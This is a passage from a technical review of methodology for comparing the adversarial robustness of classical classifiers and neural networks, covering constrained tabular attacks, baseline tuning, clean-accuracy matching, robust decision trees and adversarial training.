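The mined rules are imperfect. On a bank marketing dataset, the best set accepted 88.3% of genuine test records and caught 75.1% of the violations the researchers had introduced. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to make the recommended changes by hand on 11 real phishing pages. They evaded the detector with up to about 55% of the pages, and using the mined rules made the attack no more practical than limiting the number of changed fields did.

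*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tabular data, bases its rules on knowledge of each task. In the credit data, the attacker can't change 19 features that the lender controls. In the network traffic data, the attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes.

The attack has two stages. The first, CAPGD, is a version of PGD that adds a penalty for every broken rule and repairs the record after each step. For example, if the hostname is longer than the whole address, the penalty is the number of extra characters. The second, MOEVA, is a slower genetic search. It keeps and recombines altered records that lower the model's confidence in the correct class, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules. If the final record breaks a rule, the attack counts as a failure.

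A study that counts impossible records as successes makes the model look weaker than it is against real attackers. Running an unconstrained attack and checking the rules only at the end, to discard impossible records, may make the model look too robust, because the attack never searched for valid ones. Among networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy under unconstrained attacks and accuracy under constrained ones.

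Weak attacks have also led to wrong conclusions about constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints make models more robust, after their attacks succeeded on at most 60% of phishing records. Ben-Tov and colleagues succeeded on 87.6% under the same kind of constraints.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues attack only records from one class, such as phishing addresses, that the model initially classifies correctly. A model that labels every address as phishing would therefore have a robust accuracy of 100%, so readers also need to know each model's false alarm rate to interpret the scores.

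A valid attack can also be defined by a budget in money. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe a method by Kireev and colleagues that requires someone to set a price for changing each feature. Suppose a fraudster has $10, and a new email address costs $0.10, a verified phone number $5 and an old account $50. The fraudster can afford the email address and the phone number but not the account, however small that change looks in standardized units.

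If the price of changing a feature is proportional to the size of the change, the budget is a limit on a weighted L1 norm. For a linear model, the cheapest attack costs |w·x + b| divided by the largest value of |wᵢ|/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the price per unit of feature i. The attacker changes only the feature that moves the score most per dollar. This budget is probably closer to a real fraudster's limits than any ε, but setting the prices requires knowledge of the application, and a wrong price could change the ranking of the models.

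### Trees and networks under the same constraints

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested a random forest, XGBoost and five networks from *TabularBench* on phishing, credit and hospital data. They also tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL, tabular foundation models that are pretrained to classify new records from a set of labelled examples without further training. The attacks used a perturbation budget of 0.5 and followed *TabularBench*'s rules.

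On the credit data, the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL kept 8.5% and 10.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 52.6% for STG, a network that learns which features to use. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are as vulnerable as trees and other deep models, and sometimes more so. Like *TabularBench*, they measure accuracy only on the class the attacker wants to disguise.

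However, the same rules don't guarantee an equally strong attack. CAPGD needs a gradient, so only the genetic search can attack a forest or XGBoost directly, and the trees may look more robust for that reason. Djilani and colleagues found that altered records made with the foundation models fooled the forest and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent the other networks. Because these are transfer attacks, the difference doesn't show that the trees are less robust.

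Yadav and colleagues used *CaFA* to compare kernel machines with a fully connected network. The kernel machines were more robust on the phishing and bank marketing data, and the network was more robust on the income data. The comparison left out tree-based models and measured accuracy only on altered records that satisfy the rules. Suppose an attack on 100 records produces 40 valid records, of which the model misclassifies 30. Accuracy is 25% if only the valid records count, but 70% if the 60 invalid records count as failed attacks, as they do in *TabularBench*. If the number of valid records differs between models, the two methods may rank the models differently.

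The 2026 studies of network traffic described earlier, which limited the attacker in different ways, also don't settle whether trees or networks are more robust. A better test would add the tabular rules to the exact integer program for trees and run a constrained attack such as *CaFA* on the networks. Rules such as "the hostname is no longer than the address" are linear and can be added directly, but several of the credit rules in *TabularBench* are non-linear and would need an approximation or a different solver. Because only the trees' accuracy would be exact, this test could show that the trees are more robust, but not that the networks are.

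## Tuning the baselines and matching clean accuracy

Even with the same perturbation budget for every model, the settings a researcher chooses for each one can change robustness as much as switching to another model family. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) give an early example in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained softmax regression on MNIST with three strengths of weight decay, a penalty added to the training loss in proportion to λ times the sum of the squared weights. They compared these linear models with three small networks, none of them a CNN.

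| Model | Weight decay λ | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Softmax regression | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Softmax regression | 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder layer of 400 units with softmax | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9% | 0.086 |

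The distortion is the L2 size of the smallest perturbation they found, divided by √784 = 28 and averaged over the training images. A distortion of 0.1 is therefore an L2 distance of 2.8. (An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and here its first layer supplies the features.)

With λ = 0.0001, the linear model falls between the two ordinary networks. With λ = 0.01, it beats all three networks, so a researcher who had trained only one linear baseline could have reported either result. The lead at λ = 0.01 is probably real, because Szegedy and colleagues note that their search is exact when the loss is convex, as it is for softmax regression, while the networks' distances are only upper bounds. But the networks had very light weight decay, so the table doesn't show how robust they could have been with more.

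### Why weight decay moves the boundary

Rescaling a linear model doesn't change its predictions or the distances from inputs to its decision boundary, so weight decay makes the model more robust only if it shrinks some weights more than others.

Suppose one pixel differs a lot between two classes but its values overlap for a few images, while a second pixel differs only slightly but reliably. Without a penalty on the sum of squared weights, training may put a large weight on the second pixel to get the last few images right. Take w = (1, 10), no constant term, and the image x = (0.5, 0.05). The score is 1 and the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/√101 ≈ 0.10. The second weight contributes 100 of the 101 in the sum of squares, so the penalty acts mostly on it. With w = (1, 1), the score falls to 0.55 but the distance rises to 0.55/√2 ≈ 0.39. However, the model may now misclassify the few images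 that needed the second pixel.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports that when logistic regression is trained on 3s and 7s with L2 weight decay, the weights end up close to the average 3 minus the average 7. This is the direction m₁ − m₂ in the limit that Fawzi and colleagues derived for linear classifiers. It gives the largest possible average L2 distance to the decision boundary if the distances for misclassified images are counted as negative.

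The type of penalty also affects robustness. The L∞ distance of a linear model is its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and an L1 penalty limits that sum. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* compares two logistic regressions with about 4% test error. Under FGSM, the error rate was 43% for the model with an L1 penalty and 64% for the model with an L2 penalty. FGSM is exact for these models, and their clean accuracies are about equal, so the 21-point gap comes from the penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues found the opposite order in their 2016 tree study, where both regressions had 1.5% test error and presumably weaker penalties. Because the type and strength of the penalty can change a study's result, a description of a logistic regression baseline is incomplete without them.

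### Model complexity and input gradients

Demontis and colleagues tested regularization across several classifier families on the task of telling MNIST 8s from 9s. For each family, they trained a high-complexity version and a more strongly regularized, low-complexity version with similar clean accuracy.

| Family | High complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 | C = 0.01 |
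| RBF-SVM, γ = 0.01 | C = 100 | C = 1 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 | α = 10 |
| Network, two layers of 50 units | no weight decay | weight decay 0.01 |
| Random forest, 30 trees | unlimited depth | depth up to 8 |

C sets how heavily training penalizes errors relative to large weights, so a smaller C means more regularization. The ridge classifier is a linear model that minimizes squared error, and a larger α regularizes it more.

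They explain the effect through the size of the input gradient, which limits how far an attacker with a small budget can raise the loss. Strong regularization tends to produce a smoother function with smaller gradients. In every family they could attack with gradients, the low-complexity version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack at an L2 budget of 1. Across ten splits of the data, the difference was statistically significant for each family. An experiment on Android malware with an L1 budget showed the same pattern.

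Smaller gradients alone wouldn't have been convincing evidence, since rescaling a linear model changes its gradients but not its robustness. Errors under attack are better evidence because rescaling doesn't affect an effective attack. For the same reason, gradient size can't rank the robustness of different model families. A model with a score of 5 and a slope of 10 needs an input change of about 0.5 to flip its prediction, while one with a score of 0.1 and a slope of 1 needs only 0.1. In the digit experiment, the high-complexity logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable model.

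Demontis and colleagues also found that nonlinear models tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones. Fawzi and colleagues go further and blame adversarial examples on classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. These claims are compatible with the finding about complexity because they concern a different effect. A model that can form a curved boundary may be able to keep it far from both classes, but weak regularization may let the same model bend its boundary close to individual training examples. Comparing an untuned nonlinear model with a well-regularized linear one mixes up these two effects.

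### The settings that matter in each family

The main settings for an SVM are C and, with a Gaussian kernel, the kernel width. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the advantage of a smaller C in the RBF-SVM above, because γ = 0.01 is the same as σ ≈ 7.1, and Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack always succeeded on 3s and 4s at that width.

Yadav and colleagues varied other settings of kernel ridge regression. Small and moderate regularization strengths had little effect. Larger ones improved accuracy at high budgets on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but reduced clean accuracy, and they gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. They also compared kernels of different smoothness while keeping the length scale and regularization fixed and clean accuracy close to the best available. The smoother kernels were less robust on three of the four datasets, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. This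 is hard to reconcile with the idea that smoother models are more robust, unless PGD was less effective on the rougher kernels.

A random forest's settings include tree depth, the minimum number of training examples per leaf, and the number of trees. Deeper trees have more threshold tests, and a small change in the input can alter the vote at any of them. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, halfway between the two darkest values an MNIST pixel can have. The tree classified the image as an 8 if the pixel was above that value and as a 9 otherwise, so raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the answer. Such a split may be perfectly accurate on clean images when the pixel is nearly always black in one class.

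A larger minimum leaf size should prevent splits that separate only a few examples, but it wouldn't have removed this one, which separates many. With more trees, the attacker has to flip more votes, but this helps little if most trees test the same fragile pixels. These arguments are based on how forests work, not on measurements. Even for depth, Demontis and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, because they attacked the forests with examples made on other models. Running the exact integer program on forests that differ in one setting at a time would measure each effect, at least for forests small enough to solve.

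For a CNN, the settings to tune include weight decay, width (the number of filters or units per layer) and stopping time. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) trained LeNet on MNIST, once with weight decay of 0.0001 and once with 0.1. On ten example digits, the network with the stronger penalty needed larger L2 perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success with an L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its training set, and smaller coefficients had no regularizing benefit. These results don't contradict each other, because the penalties and networks differed, but they suggest that weight decay needs a careful search.

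The evidence on width is mixed. *Persistent Classification* (2024) recreated the table of Szegedy and colleagues and found that average distortion tended to be smaller once networks had enough parameters. In the original table, however, the network with 200 units per layer had a slightly larger distortion than the one with 100. Among CNNs, Yadav and colleagues found that WideResNet lost accuracy faster than LeNet as the budget grew, but these networks differ in more than width. The paper's appendix lists 50 epochs of training (passes through the data) for LeNet and 20 for WideResNet. Longer training can fit finer details of the training set and can also enlarge the scores until PGD's gradient disappears. To isolate the effect of training length, a researcher could save one network at several epochs and attack each copy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

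### Choosing settings by clean or robust accuracy

Researchers normally choose settings by accuracy on validation data, which are separate from the training and test data. A robustness study can choose them by either clean accuracy or accuracy under attack, and the two rules can produce opposite rankings. Suppose a study trains two versions of a CNN and two of an SVM, and its attacks are strong enough for the last column to be accurate.

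| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, light weight decay | 99% | 40% |
| CNN, heavy weight decay | 97% | 62% |
| SVM, C = 100 | 98% | 50% |
| SVM, C = 1 | 96% | 55% |

Choosing by clean accuracy selects the first CNN and the first SVM, and the SVM wins by 10 points. Choosing by robust accuracy selects the other two, and the CNN wins by 7. The first comparison shows how robust a model will be after ordinary tuning, while the second shows how robust each family can become when tuned for robustness. Both are reasonable, but a study has to apply the same rule to every family. Tuning only the SVM for robustness would give it a 15-point lead, more than it gets when either rule is applied to both families.

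Real models show the same conflict. On SVHN, the recursive feature machine of Yadav and colleagues had much higher clean accuracy than its starting kernel. It was still ahead at a budget of 2/255, with 56.6% against 53.9%, but behind at 4/255, with 36.1% against 46.0%. A robust selection rule would therefore pick a different model depending on the budget, so the study should fix the budget before the search or repeat the selection at several. (The starting kernel was very narrow, so part of its lead may be gradient masking.)

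Gradient masking is a serious danger when choosing settings by robust accuracy, because a setting that makes the attack fail scores very well even if the model is not robust. A search guided by plain gradient descent, for example, would have chosen a narrow kernel for Han and Rubinstein's Gaussian SVMs whether or not it was robust. The attack used for selection therefore needs the same checks as the one used for the final results, and the study should test at least the best few candidates against several attacks before choosing one.

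Neither rule should use the test set. Suppose 200 settings all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the study measures each on 1,000 test images, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 200 would score about 54% on average, and the best of 20 about 53%. Both scores would be too high, and the family with more settings would gain about a point only because more settings were tried. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because all the settings are tested on the same images. Choosing the setting on validation data and scoring it once on the test set avoids this bias.

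### Equal search effort

A good selection rule doesn't help a model family if nobody tried its better settings. Yadav and colleagues may have missed better settings for the undefended CNNs that they didn't tune.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 tabular datasets, without attacks, and showed how much the results depended on tuning. For each model and dataset, they tried about 400 random combinations of settings, always starting with the defaults. For every number of trials n, they plotted the test score of the model with the best validation score among the first n. Because the order of the trials is arbitrary, they shuffled it 15 times and plotted the average, with a band from the lowest to the highest result. The trees were ahead at every n, and the gap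 remained wide after many trials, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain their lead.

The same plot could show robust accuracy. Suppose every setting of an SVM gives 55% accuracy under attack, while one in ten settings of a CNN gives 65% and the rest give 45%. After n random trials, the search has found a 65% CNN with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the expected robust accuracy of the best CNN, in percent, is 45 + 20(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

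| Trials | Best CNN, on average | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 55% |
| 5 | 53.2% | 55% |
| 7 | 55.4% | 55% |
| 20 | 62.6% | 55% |

A study with five tuning trials per model would usually favor the SVM, and one with 20 would usually favor the CNN. Giving both models the same number of trials therefore isn't enough to make the ranking stable. A plot of performance against the number of trials would show that the CNN is still improving after five, which is a reason to keep searching. A study that uses both selection rules needs one plot for each.

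Equal numbers of trials may also take very different amounts of time. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, training a ten-class kernel ridge regression took about 30 seconds and training LeNet about 240, so an hour allows 120 trials of the first or 15 of the second. To account for this kind of difference, Grinsztajn and colleagues also plot their results against computing time. Whether trials or computing time is the fairer axis depends on the reader. Someone with a fixed amount of computing time cares about hours, while someone who wants to know what a model family can achieve cares more about whether its curve has flattened.

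Choosing settings by robust accuracy makes the search much slower, because every trial has to be attacked. Attacking one ten-class network at all budgets took Yadav and colleagues 15 to 30 minutes, so 400 trials would take 100 to 200 hours. Choosing by clean accuracy requires only one attack at the end. A study can save time by attacking a few hundred validation images at one budget and then testing the leading candidates more thoroughly. But if the quick attack is weak, the search may discard the best settings in favor of ones that resist only that attack.

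### When the models differ in clean accuracy

Even after thorough tuning, one family may have much lower clean accuracy than the other. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a linear model on CIFAR-10 has little accuracy to lose. In Hsain and colleagues' study, a linear SVM with HOG features classified 41.3% of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas Li and colleagues' VGG-16 reached 93.34%. The CNN could lose 52 points under attack and still roughly match the SVM's best possible result. This gap matters most at small perturbation budgets. PGD cut the same VGG-16 to 5.71% at ε = 0.01, so even a weak linear model might be more accurate at that budget. Grinsztajn and colleagues' results suggest that on tabular data, the networks are more likely to have the lower clean accuracy.

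One remedy is to compare models with matched clean accuracy, as Demontis and colleagues did within each family. Fawzi and colleagues also treat robustness as a measure of how well a classifier has captured the task only when error rates are comparable. Matching removes the CNN's advantage in clean accuracy, but it usually requires making the CNN less accurate, since the linear model can't be improved much. A researcher could do this by removing filters, stopping training early or increasing weight decay, but each method may change robustness in a different way, so the result could depend on which one the researcher chose. The result would also describe a CNN that almost nobody would use.

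The full trade-off curve avoids this choice. The researcher plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy for every setting tried and keeps those that no other setting beats on both. Among the six models of Szegedy and colleagues, with distortion in place of robust accuracy, four remain:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 98.46% | 0.065 |
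| Autoencoder layer with softmax | 98.1% | 0.086 |
| Softmax regression, λ = 0.01 | 90.6% | 0.10 |
| Softmax regression, λ = 1 | 80% | 0.14 |

The autoencoder model beats the weakly regularized softmax regression on both measures, though its distortion is an upper bound and the true value could be lower. The other two linear models are more robust than any of the networks, but their error rates are 9.4% or higher. Reporting this trade-off is more informative than calling either family more robust. The comparison still isn't fair, because none of the networks had strong weight decay, and a network with 95% accuracy and a distortion of 0.12 would beat one of the linear models on both measures.

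Plotting the curve requires training many models and attacking each one. The curve may not show that one classifier is better than the other, and it applies only to the dataset and budget tested. The researcher should choose the points on validation data and then plot their test results, since otherwise settings that did well on the test data by chance would define the curve.

Using easier datasets takes the least effort of the ways to match clean accuracy. On MNIST or a two-class problem, nearly every model can be accurate, so clean accuracy barely affects the ranking. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded datasets as too easy if logistic regression scored within 5% of both a network and a boosted model. Researchers who want to compare robustness from equal starting points would choose those datasets.

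However, the ranking or the size of a lead may not hold on harder data. For example, the narrower RBF-SVM of Fawzi and colleagues lost most of its lead over the linear SVM when the task changed from digits to photographs. Reducing a hard dataset to two classes doesn't necessarily equalize the models' clean accuracy, since the two SVMs' test errors still differed by about 8 percentage points on airplanes and automobiles.

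## Comparing defended with undefended models

Tuning can change a model's robustness a lot, but a defence can change it far more. Suppose a study reports that an adversarially trained CNN keeps 88% accuracy under attack and an ordinary random forest keeps 5%. The 83-point gap could come from the kind of model or from the defence, and this comparison can't separate the two because the models differ in both.

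### Filling in the missing models

To separate them, the study also needs an undefended CNN and a defended forest. All the robust accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Undefended | Defended | Gain from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 2% | 88% | 86 points |
| Random forest | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| CNN's lead | −3 points | 28 points | |

The bottom row compares the two families. The forest is slightly more robust when neither model is defended, but the CNN leads by 28 points when both are. The right-hand column shows how much each family gains from its defence.

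If the forest is defended first, the defence accounts for 55 of the original 83 points, and replacing the forest with a defended CNN accounts for the other 28. If the undefended CNN replaces the forest first, the score falls by 3 points, and defending the CNN then adds 86. The model family has no single share of the gap because the defence adds 31 points more to the CNN than to the forest. The 3-point loss is the relevant figure for someone who has to use an undefended model, and the 28-point gain is the relevant figure for someone who can train a defended one.

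The two families can't use the same defence, because the usual one for CNNs needs a gradient and forests don't have one. The CNNs' 28-point lead is therefore the gap when each family uses its best available defence. Researchers have put much more work into defending CNNs than into defending forests, so a better defence for forests might shrink the lead.

### Defended linear models

For a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. By the same argument that gives the distance to the boundary, an attacker with budget ε in the norm Lp can lower the margin by exactly ε‖w‖_q. The SVM's usual loss, called the hinge loss, then becomes

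max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q).

For logistic regression, the loss under attack is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q)). Minimizing this loss, or the corresponding hinge loss, is adversarial training, but it doesn't require running an attack because the formula already includes the strongest attack that ignores the limits on pixel values. With w = (3, −4) and an L∞ budget of 0.05, every margin falls by 0.35. An example with a margin of 2 still has no hinge loss, but the loss for an example with a margin of 1 rises from 0 to 0.35.

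The extra term looks like a regularization penalty, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved when the two are the same. Their attacker has one budget c for the whole training set, so the sizes of all the changes must add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, minimizing the worst-case hinge loss is equivalent to minimizing

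c‖w‖_q + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The condition matters because it guarantees at least one misclassified example. The attacker can use the whole budget on that example and raise the total loss by exactly c‖w‖_q, and spreading the budget over several examples can't raise it more. If the data are separable, every example may have some extra margin, and the penalty is only an upper limit on the increase in loss.

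The standard SVM penalizes the square of the L2 norm, which Xu and colleagues show is equivalent to penalizing the norm itself after a change of c. An ordinary SVM therefore already has some defence against L2 attacks, though it may be very weak. If c = 10 is shared across 10,000 training examples, the attacker can move each one by only 0.001 on average. Xu and colleagues argue that it is too pessimistic to let every example move by the full amount at once. That is reasonable for noise, but an attacker at test time can change every input by the full ε, so the formula with ε inside the loss is the better defence for a robustness study.

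A stronger regularization penalty gradually moves a linear model towards a defended one, so it is hard to say what counts as an "undefended" linear model. The norm of the penalty also matters, since an L2 penalty corresponds to an L2 attacker and an L1 penalty to an L∞ attacker.

The equivalence also holds for kernel SVMs, but for changes to the kernel's features rather than to the pixels. Yadav and colleagues think the resulting limit is often too conservative, and they used the gradient penalty described earlier for their defended kernel models.

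### Robust decision trees

A decision tree resists small changes to its input only if its thresholds are far from the data. Ordinary training doesn't account for this distance and chooses the split that best separates the classes, often as measured by Gini impurity. If the two classes make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the points on one side of a split, that side's impurity is 1 − p₀² − p₁², which is 0 for a single class and 0.5 for an even mix. The split's score is the average impurity of the two sides, weighted by the number of points on each, and lower is better.

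Suppose a tree has to split eight harmless and eight malicious files, and only the malicious ones can move.

| | Left side | Right side | Malicious files within ε of the threshold | Score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 6 harmless | 2 harmless, 8 malicious | 7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Split B | 6 harmless, 2 malicious | 2 harmless, 6 malicious | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Ordinary training picks split A. But an attacker can move six malicious files to A's left side, which leaves an even mix on both sides and makes the split useless. Robust training compares the splits' scores under attack and picks split B.

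Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced this method for single trees and boosted trees in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Finding the worst way to move the examples is generally intractable when many are close to the threshold. For boosted trees, they therefore score only four cases and use the worst score: leaving the nearby examples where they are, moving them all to the left, moving them all to the right, and swapping the two sides.

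The comparison is between ordinary and robust boosted models with the same number of trees. It covers the five datasets on which the exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues could finish, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Training ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Average L∞ distance, ordinary | Average L∞ distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
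| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The defence multiplied the average distance by almost five on the digits but by only 1.2 on ijcnn1. On cod-rna it lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points, and the average distance of 0.054 is still far below the training budget of 0.2. With that average, at most 27% of the attacked examples can withstand a change of 0.2, so a model trained for a given ε is not necessarily robust at that ε.

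The digit models also show that a weak attack can understate a robust model's advantage. A decision-based attack found average distances of 0.168 for the ordinary model and 0.406 for the robust one, a ratio of 2.4, whereas the exact ratio is 4.9. The attack overestimated the ordinary model's distance much more than the robust model's, so using it on both didn't cancel the error.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether shallower trees would help as much as robust splitting. On MNIST, ordinary boosted models were far less robust than those with robust splitting at every depth they tried. They also report gains for random forests on three datasets.

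Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, made the search faster with an algorithm called GROOT. If only malicious examples can move, the most harmful number to put on the left side is

(L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀)/(L₀ + R₀),

rounded to a whole number and kept within what the attacker can reach. L₀ and R₀ are the harmless examples on each side, L₁ and R₁ are the malicious ones that are too far away to switch, and I₁ is the number that can switch. For split A this gives (6 × 8 − 0)/8 = 6. Because this takes the same time however many examples can move, GROOT's training time grows with the size of the dataset about as fast as an ordinary tree's. Vos and Verwer report that it is about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier method that uses a numerical solver, with competitive accuracy under attack.

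GROOT also allows a separate limit for each feature, which suits tabular data better than a single ε. A feature can be fixed, move in only one direction, or move by different amounts up and down. The setting ρ is the expected share of attackers who alter their inputs. A low ρ favors clean accuracy, so a study that tests every input under attack should set it to 1.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train using a guaranteed limit on the worst case instead of an estimate of it. A stump is a tree with a single test, so it depends on only one feature, and the worst case for a sum of stumps is easy to find one feature at a time. If the stumps on pixel 1 can fall to a total of −0.2 within the budget and those on pixel 2 to +0.1, the lowest possible score is −0.1. For deeper trees, they use the simple certificate described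 earlier, based on the most harmful reachable leaf of each tree, and choose new trees to improve it. Their boosted trees had a robust error of at most 12.5% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3. This guarantee is stronger than that of Chen and colleagues, who certified 78% of images for their robust model at ε = 0.2, although the older certificate may have been looser.

### Adversarially trained CNNs

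Mądry and colleagues train a network's weights θ to solve a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current network to find a harmful δ for every image. It then computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights and updates the weights to reduce that loss. For the next batch, it runs PGD again on the updated network. Unlike in the linear case, PGD doesn't always find the maximum loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust.

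Adversarial training needs a large enough network. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a tiny CNN with layers of 2 and 4 filters. It could learn the digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, it gave every image the same label. Larger versions learned successfully. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under PGD after adversarial training, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for a wider one. Some of Chen and colleagues' robust tree models also had to be deeper than the ordinary ones to match their clean accuracy. Comparing defended and undefended models of the same size may therefore put the defended one at a disadvantage.

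With both defences available, published results on MNIST come close to filling in the four-model table with real numbers. The L∞ budget is 0.3.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0% | 93.3% to 94.0% |
| Boosted trees | at most about 4% | at least 87.5% |

The undefended CNN comes from Schott and colleagues, and the defended CNN is the verified network in the AutoAttack study, which uses a provable defence instead of PGD training. The limit for undefended trees follows from their exact average distance of 0.014, since at most two of the 50 attacked images can have a distance of 0.3 or more. These models come from different studies, so small differences between them mean little. But each family gains more than 80 points from its defence, while the defended CNN leads the defended trees by at most 6.5. A study that compared only the defended CNN with the undefended trees would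 report a lead of about 90 points.

The CNN has a larger advantage on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Hein guaranteed only 25.3% robust accuracy for their trees, whereas the best defended networks keep about 75% accuracy under attack. The true gap is probably smaller than 50 points, because the figure for the trees is a lower bound and the figure for the networks is an upper bound.

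### Tuning the defended model

A defended model also needs tuning, and for adversarial training the most important setting may be when to stop. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 and tracked robust accuracy. The network's accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate but only 48.6% by the end of training, even though the network was still improving on attacked training images.

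Stopping training at the best point gained 8.2 points without any change to the method. Rice and colleagues found that this was enough to match nearly all the later improvements on adversarial training, including TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues had based on their analysis of boundary error. Some of the progress reported between 2017 and 2020 therefore came from comparing new methods with a baseline that had been trained for too long.

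If a study trains its defended CNN for a fixed number of epochs and finds that a kernel machine beats it by five points, early stopping could reverse the order. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop because it can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. The study has to attack a validation set at regular intervals during training to decide when to stop, and it should choose the number of boosted trees in the same way.

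Early stopping alone cannot match later gains. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) added millions of synthetic images to the training set, and its best CIFAR-10 network kept about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The extra images also reduce the overfitting that Rice and colleagues found. A study that still uses the 2017 network, with its 45.8% accuracy under PGD, would underestimate what a defended CNN can do by at least 25 points.

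### Training for one attack and testing with another

A defence trains a model to resist changes only up to the training budget, ε. Suppose split B in the example was trained with ε = 0.1 and every file is 0.15 from the threshold. The split classifies 12 of the 16 files correctly, and no attack with a budget of 0.1 can change that. If the test budget is 0.2 and all the files can move, an attacker can push every correctly classified file across the threshold, and accuracy falls to zero. A different split that classifies only ten files correctly but keeps them 0.3 from the threshold would still get all ten right under this attack, and training with ε = 0.2 might have found it.

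Yadav and colleagues trained a LeNet against attacks of size 16/255 but tested it at 40/255. In the same study, they trained networks against L2 attacks of size 1 and tested them at sizes up to 6. A fairer accuracy curve would use a separate defended model for each of several attack budgets. If training several models takes too long, the plot should at least mark the training budget.

Whether a mismatch between norms is harmful can depend on its direction. The L∞ size of a change is never larger than its L2 or L1 size, so a model that resists every L∞ change of up to 0.3 also resists every L2 or L1 change of up to 0.3, though the usual L2 budgets are larger than the L∞ ones. When Chen and colleagues trained single trees against L∞ attacks, the average L1 distance on the breast cancer data rose from 0.270 to 0.534 and the average L2 distance from 0.209 to 0.504.

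Resisting changes to a few pixels does not guarantee resistance to an L∞ attacker, who can change all of them slightly. Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened trees are weak under norms other than L0. Vos and Verwer take this as evidence that the threat model used in training has to match the one used in testing closely. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that each round of hardening affects only the trees added afterwards, so the first, fragile trees stay in the model and an attacker can still exploit them.

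Chen and colleagues' own method did much better on the same digits, but it changed both the norm and the training method, so its result doesn't show which explanation is right. Repeating Kantchelian and colleagues' procedure with L∞ examples would distinguish between the two explanations. If the model still gained no L∞ robustness, the fragile early trees would be the more likely cause.

The attacker's permitted actions can also differ between training and testing. A GROOT tree trained on the assumption that attackers alter only malicious files may put its thresholds very close to the harmless files. That is sensible for a malware detector, but the tree would do badly in a benchmark that attacks both classes.

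### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular model and defence under test. Without an adaptive attack, a defence that only blocks the usual attack looks as good as one that makes the model robust. This error overstates the robustness of only the defended models, so it inflates the gain from the defence and can reverse the ranking of classical classifiers and convolutional networks.

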